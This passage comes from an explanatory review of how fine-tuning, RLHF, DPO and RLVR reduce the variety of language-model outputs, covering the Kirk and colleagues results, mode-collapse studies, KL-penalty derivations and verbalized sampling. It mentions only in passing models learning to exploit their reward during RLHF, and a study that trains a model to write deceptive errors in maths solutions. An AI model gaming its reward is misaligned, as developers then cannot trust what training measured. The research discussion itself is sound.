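- AlpacaEval, a collection drawn from several public datasets of instructions and conversations;
- sequential instructions, which text-davinci-003 wrote for the study and which ask for several linked steps. One asks for a summary of the Cold War, an explanation of its outcome and a discussion of its significance today.

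GPT-4 judged each output against a reference, which was a human-written summary for the summarisation task and an answer by text-davinci-003 for the instruction-following task.

### Better answers, but not always a smaller drop

A model's ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs can be measured by its win rate on them or by its generalisation gap, which is how far its win rate falls compared with familiar inputs. The two measures can rank models differently. If one model's win rate falls from 50% to 35% and another's falls from 30% to 20%, the first has the higher win rate on both kinds of input but also the larger gap.

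| Unfamiliar test | Order by win rate | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF outperformed SFT on every test, with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That is probably the result that matters to someone choosing a model. But on two of the three tests with unfamiliar inputs, RLHF's performance dropped about as much as SFT's, so its lead there seems to come from better performance overall rather than greater robustness. Kirk and colleagues conclude in the abstract that RLHF generalises better, particularly when the inputs differ more from the training data, but in the discussion they describe the results as mixed once they take performance on familiar inputs into account.

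RLHF looked slightly better when GPT-4 compared its answers directly with SFT's. Its win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. Best-of-16's win rate against SFT rose by about the same amount, so even this small advantage doesn't require reinforcement learning.

The evidence for a smaller drop therefore comes mainly from the sequential instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs become less familiar, which might explain why RLHF models do so well with real users' varied requests. That is plausible, but one test set can't establish a trend. Length is another possible explanation. AlpacaFarm's RLHF model wrote answers more than twice as long as its SFT model's, and a request with three parts leaves more room for a longer answer to do better. The longer answer may well deserve to win if the shorter one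 skips a step. The win rates aren't adjusted for length, so they can't show how much of RLHF's advantage comes from length.

The news results suggest that the ability to judge summaries carried over to a new kind of text better than the ability to write them. In best-of-16, the SFT model writes the candidates and the reward model chooses among them. If both models had become worse on news, best-of-16 should have had a larger gap than SFT, but the two gaps were the same. The reward model predicted human choices correctly 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. People also agree with one another less often about news, so the reward model itself may have become hardly any worse.

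### How far to trust the judge

In one of two checks against human judgments, Kirk and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. GPT-4 picked the human-preferred summary 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news. Pairs of people agreed with each other at similar rates, roughly 70% and 66%.

In the other check, two people and GPT-4 compared summaries from the study's own SFT and RLHF models with the reference summaries for 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles.

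| Summaries | Judge | RLHF win rate | SFT win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-4 | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit | People | 48% | 40% |
| News | GPT-4 | 24% | 8% |
| News | People | 30% | 30% |

Kirk and colleagues take this as good agreement, and GPT-4 did match the human labels on 69–74% of individual comparisons. But on the 25 news articles, the unfamiliar test, GPT-4 gave RLHF six wins and SFT two, while people saw no difference. With so few articles, chance could easily account for the disagreement, but the study still has no human evidence for RLHF's lead on news. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did rate the Reddit-trained RLHF model's news summaries above the SFT model's, although the RLHF summaries were longer.

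A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues split the Reddit data in three separate ways, by length, sentiment and forum. They trained on posts of fewer than 245 words and tested on longer ones, trained on the more negative half and tested on the rest, and trained on posts from a relationships forum and tested on posts from other forums. At the largest size, best-of-N again beat RLHF, and RLHF again beat SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar posts. RLHF's generalisation gap shrank as the models grew.

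A separate reward model, trained on the full set of human preferences, evaluated the outputs in these experiments. This favours any method that optimises a reward learned from similar preferences, as both RLHF and best-of-N do, so the OPT results add less support than one might expect from the number of models.

### Sixteen versions of the same summary

RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same input. With LLaMA, RLHF scored much lower than SFT on both word-based and embedding-based measures of this per-input diversity. Diversity across inputs differed only slightly. In Kirk and colleagues' plots of diversity against win rate, per-input scores on EAD, the word-based measure, range from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, while across-input scores range from about 0.85 to 0.87.

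The OPT results come with exact figures, averaged over the three ways of splitting the data.

| Model size and metric | Per input: SFT | Per input: RLHF | Across inputs: SFT | Across inputs: RLHF | Across inputs: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 125 million, embeddings | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 1.3 billion, EAD | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
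| 1.3 billion, embeddings | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion, EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6.7 billion, embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The largest RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same input, and its per-input diversity scores were close to the minimum. Sixteen identical copies of a summary with no repeated phrases would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, and this model scored 0.07. Its embedding score of 0.06 means that the average similarity between two of its summaries was 0.94. LLaMA lost less diversity, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training run, but diversity fell in all of them.

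The across-input results also bear on mode collapse, which in its strong form is the idea that RLHF pulls a model towards one style or a few topics whatever the prompt. Kirk and colleagues found a small across-input difference, which they believe is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse. They also write that RLHF consistently lowered the embedding score for OPT. In their table, RLHF scores lower than SFT at the four smaller model sizes, but both score 0.73 at 6.7 billion parameters. The evidence for this broader kind of collapse is therefore much weaker than the evidence about repeated answers. However, summaries of 500 different posts have to differ somewhat because the posts do, so the score has less room to fall.

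With LLaMA, RLHF made no meaningful difference to the logical metric, either per input or across inputs. With OPT, however, the largest RLHF model scored −1.54 per input and its SFT counterpart 0.06, so the RLHF model's summaries implied one another far more often. (Scores below −1 can't be simple averages of the pair scores, so the order of the two scores is easier to interpret than the size of the gap.) The across-input version is hard to interpret for either family. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out that NLI diversity was designed for several responses to one input. A summary about a landlord and a summary about a lost dog will rarely imply or contradict each other, whichever model wrote them.

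### Is the reward model to blame?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain RLHF's lower across-input diversity. Best-of-16 selected summaries with the same reward model that RLHF trained on, but with LLaMA its across-input diversity was similar to or higher than SFT's on the first two metrics.

This is reasonable, but it leaves the much larger per-input loss unexplained, because the published per-input comparison covers only SFT and RLHF. Best-of-16 also optimizes the reward only lightly. By the formula Gao and colleagues used, it moves the output distribution a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 from the SFT model. The scale on Kirk and colleagues' chart of their RLHF run extends to 15, so RLHF seems to have moved much further. Some of the difference between the methods may come from how strongly each one optimized the reward.

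If so, a larger KL penalty, which holds RLHF closer to the SFT model, should help. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA on the summarisation task with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. The larger penalties generally made the summaries worse, as one might expect, but also less varied.

This result is strange because the SFT model is the more varied of the two, so a stronger pull towards it should restore variety, at least if training finds the best solution to the objective. Kirk and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Raising β was not a workable remedy in their setup, but four settings on one task are not enough to conclude that KL penalties reduce variety in general.

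### Which method for which use?

Given this trade-off, Kirk and colleagues recommend RLHF for chatbots, which have to handle unfamiliar requests. They suggest that SFT may be preferable for writing stories, for generating varied hostile prompts to test other models, and for any system that samples many answers and keeps the good ones. Best-of-N suits cases where the reward model is likely to remain reliable and the extra computation is feasible.

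The advice about stories goes well beyond what Kirk and colleagues measured. All their published diversity results come from summarisation, where, as they note, variety matters less than it does in a chatbot. They also ran initial tests on the AlpacaFarm instruction-following models and found no meaningful difference in diversity between them. They suspect this is because the metrics were designed for outputs of about a sentence, and because RLHF answers are longer, which can distort the scores. But the models may really have been about equally varied. These tests can't show which explanation is right, and people never rated the diversity of any of the outputs.

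The choice between RLHF and SFT may also be less stark than the advice implies, because the study varied the training method but not the supervised data. Later work has varied the data too. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT on more varied prompts can match reinforcement learning on unfamiliar decision-making tasks. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) find that the stage at which a newer model loses output diversity depends on its training data. Kirk and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, when RLHF usually followed a single round of SFT.

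## Which stage of training reduces variety?

Much of the loss of variety happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training. Two studies from 2026 measured open models after every stage, and in both the largest drop came at SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually reduced variety further, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed it little on average. The size of each loss depends heavily on the training data, and neither study includes RLHF in the strict sense.

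### A model that had not been through RLHF

A mistake about one model contributed a good deal to the belief that RLHF causes mode collapse. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus and was then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described the odd behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The original title ended with "due to RLHF".

Text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", saying that the question has no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When janus rewrote part of a reply, the model usually returned to the same ending. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Janus also raised the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Little changed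 at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became gibberish.

Janus soon learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model, and added a correction to the post. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* repeats the correction, and its comments record what OpenAI later disclosed: it had trained text-davinci-002 by SFT, on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7, and had used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

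RLHF could still have indirectly reduced the variety of text-davinci-002's outputs. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the highly rated outputs used for SFT came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had gone through RLHF, SFT could have passed their tendencies on to text-davinci-002.

A 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested the random-number question on text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, which did not collapse onto 97 as the supervised model did. The follow-up also compared entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two trained models. The base model in this comparison was code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI had built both trained models. Janus had used davinci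 instead, so some of the contrast Janus found may have come from the difference in base models.

However, choosing one number is a narrow test of variety. A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that a model can vary its wording widely and still end every story with a wedding party. The same commenter had tried to write Japanese waka verse with both models, and found that text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily but text-davinci-003 didn't produce a single usable poem.

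### Measuring variety after each stage

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled setup and measured both kinds of variety after each step: how widely a model spread its probability over the next token, and how much its complete outputs differed. They found that SFT and the reward-based step affected the two kinds differently, so which stage reduces variety depends partly on which kind one measures.

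Which stage reduces variety also seems to depend on the task. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's work traces the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step. For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) points to SFT. During SFT, the models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but their chance of solving it within several attempts quickly fell, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse this drop.

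Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, followed a single model, OLMo 2 7B, through all its released stages. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored the set with a separate base model:

diversity = C × a

Here, *a* is how hard an answer is to predict, in bits per byte, when the other nine are already in the scoring model's prompt. *C* measures plausibility and stops random noise from counting as variety. If answers average 1 bit per byte on their own, *C* is 2⁻¹, or 0.5. If adding the other nine to the prompt lowers this to 0.8 bits, then *a* is 0.8 and the score is *C* × *a* = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the ten answers are copies of one another, *a* and the score both fall almost to zero.

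| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of varied output | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall on the first set and over 60% on the second. DPO accounts for most of the rest. Khoriaty and colleagues describe the drop from SFT to DPO as statistically significant on both sets. Their table gives a p-value of 1.0 for AlpacaEval, which would mean no evidence of a drop, but the size and consistency of the drop suggest a misprint.

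The share they assign to SFT may be somewhat too high. The base model received each prompt as plain text, while the later models received it in a chat format. A base model tends to wander away from the question, as the example about President Bush showed, so some of the variety that SFT removed may have been text that didn't answer the prompt.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues varied the training data as well as the stage. They studied Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from three separate lines of training that start from the same base model.

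- **Think** is the reasoning line. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs came next, then RLVR.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, with the reasoning removed. DPO and RLVR followed, as for Think.
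- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO, and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It comes in six versions with different rewards, such as solving mathematics problems or writing working code.

The team tested all 13 models on 15 tasks: three in summarisation, three in code, four in reasoning and factual questions, two in following instructions, two in contested or open-ended conversation, and one in story writing. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt and removed any reasoning text, leaving only the final answers. The table shows the percentage change from the base model in semantic diversity, an embedding-based measure that Kirk and colleagues also used.

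| Line of training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT began from the Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, so this second round of SFT must have raised the figure to 62%, an increase the Instruct row does not show directly. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources, though they acknowledge that retraining an already narrow model may have effects of its own. Either way, SFT caused both the largest loss and the largest gain in the study. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, likewise found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources can preserve more of a model's range of outputs.

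DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's. Think probably lost less because its answers were already so similar before DPO. But the two lines also used different preference pairs, which could also explain the gap, and nobody trained one line on the other's pairs to find out. DPO slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and code tasks.

Think and Instruct finished with almost the same level of variety, though they took different routes. Broader SFT data preserved variety at first, but preference training then removed most of the advantage. Developers who want varied outputs would therefore need to attend to both stages.

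The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they also improved much less than Instruct and Think. Their first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, ranged from 50% to 61%, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Variety is easier to preserve when training changes a model's behaviour only a little, so RL-Zero's diversity is weaker evidence in favour of reinforcement learning than it first appears. The reward also mattered. The version trained to follow precise instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and a version trained on code kept 88%.

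Some effects were also much larger than the average. On GSM8K, RLVR reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity, probably because the reward concentrated the model's answers on one way of solving each problem.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because they reason before answering. Making the models skip their reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 to 32 points on six tasks with checkable answers, but the answers stayed just as similar on nearly every task. The loss of variety must therefore come from what the models learned.

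### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Losing variety is not a problem if the lost answers were wrong. Suppose a base model attempts a problem 16 times and gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones. Training that replaces the wrong answers with correct ones makes the answers less varied but more useful.

To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all outputs and once for only the correct ones. For example, if diversity fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all outputs and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, half of the drop would be narrowing among correct answers.

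The share of the drop in variety that remained when the team counted only correct outputs differed widely between tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests precise instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. The figures for code may be too low, because embeddings designed for ordinary text can miss differences in how programs work. When the team compared the structure of correct programs instead, Think's were noticeably uniform.

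A model whose correct answers vary less gains less from being sampled many times. On the programming test HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. Given 16 attempts, Instruct overtook it, with 98.2% against 95.7%. Majority voting, which returns the most common of several answers, also helps a less varied model less. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by only 7, because the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied.

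### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Stories can't be checked against an answer key, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to compare stories written from the same prompts. It chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. That gap is very large, even though a base model is fairly easy to beat.

The stories from Think and Instruct were also much more alike than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which converts the similarities between outputs into an effective number of different ones. Sixteen identical stories would score 1, and sixteen completely dissimilar stories would score 16. The base model scored 6.9. Think and Instruct scored about 2.6, so a user who asked either of them for 16 stories would get the equivalent of two or three distinct ones.

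On the word-based measure, diversity rose from 0.23 for the base model's stories to 0.80 for Think's, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models use varied wording to express much the same content. The base model's low score may also reflect repetition within its stories, which would lower the word-based score without making the stories more like each other.

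RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. None of its rewards were for story writing. The study therefore has no example of training that made stories much better while keeping them varied.

These results complicate Kirk and colleagues' suggestion that SFT may be preferable to RLHF for stories. Averaged over the 15 tasks, nearly all of Think's loss of variety had occurred by the end of SFT, so stopping there would have preserved very little extra variety.

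### Where RLHF fits in

The reinforcement learning in Karouzos's main comparison is RLVR, so the small changes in variety at that stage are weak evidence about RLHF. The developers also left out the KL penalty. DPO is the study's only test of preference training. It reduced variety by 4 to 23 points, and GPT models, not people, judged some of the preference pairs.

RLHF itself appears to reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues found that per-input diversity fell steeply between the SFT model and the RLHF model, a drop that SFT cannot explain. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a related effect in much larger models at ByteDance, with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. They trained with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. A learned reward model compared answers with references, and programs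 checked some of the reasoning tasks. The entropy of the models' responses fell throughout training. Shen and colleagues think the two main obstacles to getting more out of RLHF are this fall in entropy and models learning to exploit the reward.

Entropy is measured over tokens, so it can't show how many different ideas the ByteDance models lost. Neither study measured both the drop in variety from base model to SFT and the drop from SFT to RLHF, so we can't tell how much each stage contributes. Together, though, the results suggest that RLHF can reduce a model's variety considerably even after SFT has done so.

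### Learning from one answer or from many

SFT usually gives credit only for the reference answer, which helps explain why it narrows outputs. If a problem has both an algebraic and a geometric solution and the reference is algebraic, the model gets no credit for the geometric one.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They compared ordinary SFT with reinforcement learning by GRPO, the algorithm used in the BLEU experiment. They also tried trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS), which keeps the SFT loss but varies the answers the model trains on. TMS saves ten copies of the model during an ordinary SFT run, has each copy answer the training problems, and trains a fresh model mostly on those answers.

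| Training | Correct at first attempt | Solved within 100 attempts | Entropy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| SFT on single references | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |
| TMS | 62.8% | 74.0% | 1.28 |

If these entropies use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 12 equally likely answers for the untrained model, 2.3 after SFT, 3.9 after reinforcement learning and 3.6 after TMS. Some of the decline reflects improvement, because each problem has one right answer. But the three trained models were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why SFT narrowed the answers most. TMS kept nearly as much variety as reinforcement learning without a reward, which suggests that the single references reduced variety more than the SFT loss itself did.

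The SFT run may have gone on too long to be a fair baseline. Its accuracy matches that of a 5,000-step run whose loss on held-out references was lowest at step 1,000 and then more than doubled. Stopping at step 1,000 might have preserved more variety, but accuracy at that point was only 56.5%. The experiment's reinforcement learning was also not RLHF, so a learned reward could have produced a different result.

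*TMS* found that SFT slightly raised the share of problems solved within 100 tries, while *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found a decline. Both found that SFT concentrated the model's answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to copying a narrow range of examples, and reports that it gets worse as models grow.

If narrow examples are the problem, SFT on examples with a natural spread ought to bring variety back. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with people. Their measure is the collision ratio:

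R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

If people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers to a survey question, the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model gives those answers with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the chance that two of its responses match is 0.665, so R is 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75. An R above 1 means that the model's answers are less varied than people's.

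Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The models had already been through post-training, so here SFT corrected a lack of variety left by earlier training.

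Fine-tuning on a small amount of data could at first move a model further from the human level. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to that level, but early in fine-tuning its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before falling again.

On programming problems, the two Qwen models initially wrote more varied programs than people did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Typical ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 is the human level. The ratio here used the average similarity between two programs' structures, because two complete programs almost never match exactly. SFT on people's accepted solutions moved all four models towards 1, making the Qwen models less varied and the Gemma models more varied.

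This is because, as the paper proves, the model's chance of a match can differ from the people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. With enough representative data, SFT reduces this divergence, whether the model's chance of a match starts above or below the people's.

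Survey data suit this purpose unusually well because thousands of people have answered the same questions. An ordinary SFT dataset with one answer per prompt gives the model much less information about how widely good answers vary. A model can also match the amount of variety in people's answers without matching how often they give each answer. If people split 70 to 30 on a question and a model splits 30 to 70, the collision ratio is exactly 1, even though the model gives the minority answer most often.

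## Why does preference training narrow outputs, and can that be avoided?

Preference training narrows outputs largely because its usual objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The preference data also contribute, since people tend to choose familiar-sounding text. Much of the narrowing is avoidable, as researchers have recovered some of the lost variety by changing the prompt or the training, often with little drop in quality.

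### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

With the same rewards, RLHF and DPO aim for the same solution. For a given prompt, they look for the probabilities π(y) that maximise the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model, and the sums run over all possible answers.

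Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the best solution no such move can raise the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Calculus gives that worth as

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the result for answer A by the result for answer B removes Z:

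π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The reward gap is in the exponent, and dividing it by a small β makes it larger.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how preference training handles disagreement among people. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and 60% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The optimal trained model then favours A by 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β at 1, that is 1.5 to 1, which matches the split among people. With β at 0.1, it is about 58 to 1.

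| β | Probability of A if 60% prefer it | Probability of A if 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 94.1% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, even a 55–45 split over which of two synonyms sounds better would become 88–12.

Amplifying the majority can be useful. If the people who chose B overlooked a mistake in it, a good model should rarely give B. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this may be random error. When disagreement is random error, amplification works like a majority vote. It does harm when both answers are good, or when people disagree because they have different values.

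The percentages describe a model that has fully reached the solution, and real training usually stops earlier. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Still, the formula predicts that raising β preserves more variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 did this in a 2-billion-parameter model, though it lowered the reward somewhat. Kirk and colleagues had found that raising β reduced variety in their summarisation experiment.

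### Why the KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety

One objection is that the KL penalty makes collapse impossible. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* about a model that learns to write deceptive errors in mathematical solutions. They derive the same solution and note that the exponential is always positive, so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. They conclude that the model cannot "collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

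No answer's probability falls to zero, but an answer can still become so unlikely that it almost never appears. With β at 0.1, B has a probability of 1.7% in the 60–40 example, so 16 samples would all be A about 76% of the time. In the 80–20 example, B would appear about once in a million samples. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

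### When several answers are equally good

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a narrow model is often a sign that training has worked. They show that training moves the model towards the solution above, and that this solution is itself narrow under common settings. For example, with β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000.

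If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and training leaves their ratio the same as in the starting model. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 90 times as often as with geometry, and a program gives both solutions a reward of 1. After ideal training, the ratio is still 90 to 1, whatever the value of β. Such ties are common in RLVR, where training makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't make the balance between correct answers more even.

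Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without a KL penalty, as in many recent reasoning models, any split of probability between equally rewarded answers is optimal, even one that gives a single answer all of it. The split a model learns then depends on how training proceeds.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows why reinforcement learning tends to favor the more common correct answer. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each correct answer scores 0.4 above average. But the model samples the first answer twice as often, so that answer gets a total push of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with 0.2 ×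 0.4 = 0.08 for the second, and its lead grows.

The push toward a single answer weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and correct answers score only slightly above it. Training could therefore end well before the model gives only one answer, although Sinha and colleagues call that collapse inevitable.

Both teams propose changing the rewards. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current group of samples. In a simple grid task with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled mostly on one region, while their version covered all four. GX-Chen and colleagues instead add reward to good answers that the starting model rarely gives. In the algebra example with β at 0.1, adding 0.1 × log 90, or about 0.45, to the geometric solution's reward would make it as likely as the algebraic one. They report that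 their method increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

Other researchers have tried replacing the usual penalty, reverse KL, with alternatives such as forward KL, which swaps the two distributions being compared. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which forward KL gave the most variety but reduced accuracy. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a better choice of penalty can reduce the loss of variety in RLVR. But GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis shows that forward KL can also favour a narrow set of answers.

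### People prefer familiar text

The reward itself may also favour common answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting pattern in preference data typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they model it as

reward = true quality + α × log π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Training towards this reward, with the base model as the starting point, gives

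π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Equally good answers keep their original proportions if α is zero, but more typical answers gain probability relative to less typical ones if α is positive. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β. The exponent is then 2, and the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Answers that had higher probability under a base model tended to receive higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base.

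This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but it doesn't show that familiarity is the reason. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer and better organised one may be both more predictable and more helpful. The estimate of α is also hard to apply to training. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the average log probability per token and ratings on HelpSteer's own scale, so combining it with a typical β would be misleading.

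Typicality bias in preference data also can't explain diversity lost before preference training. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tülu 3 70B models for poems, semantic diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop happened during SFT.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also found a remedy that requires no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. A narrowed model usually responds to a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for several jokes is a range of jokes.

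In one example, the prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary requests produced three stories about a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, one about the last star in the universe going out, and one about a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

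| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for five at once produced nearly all of the gain. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

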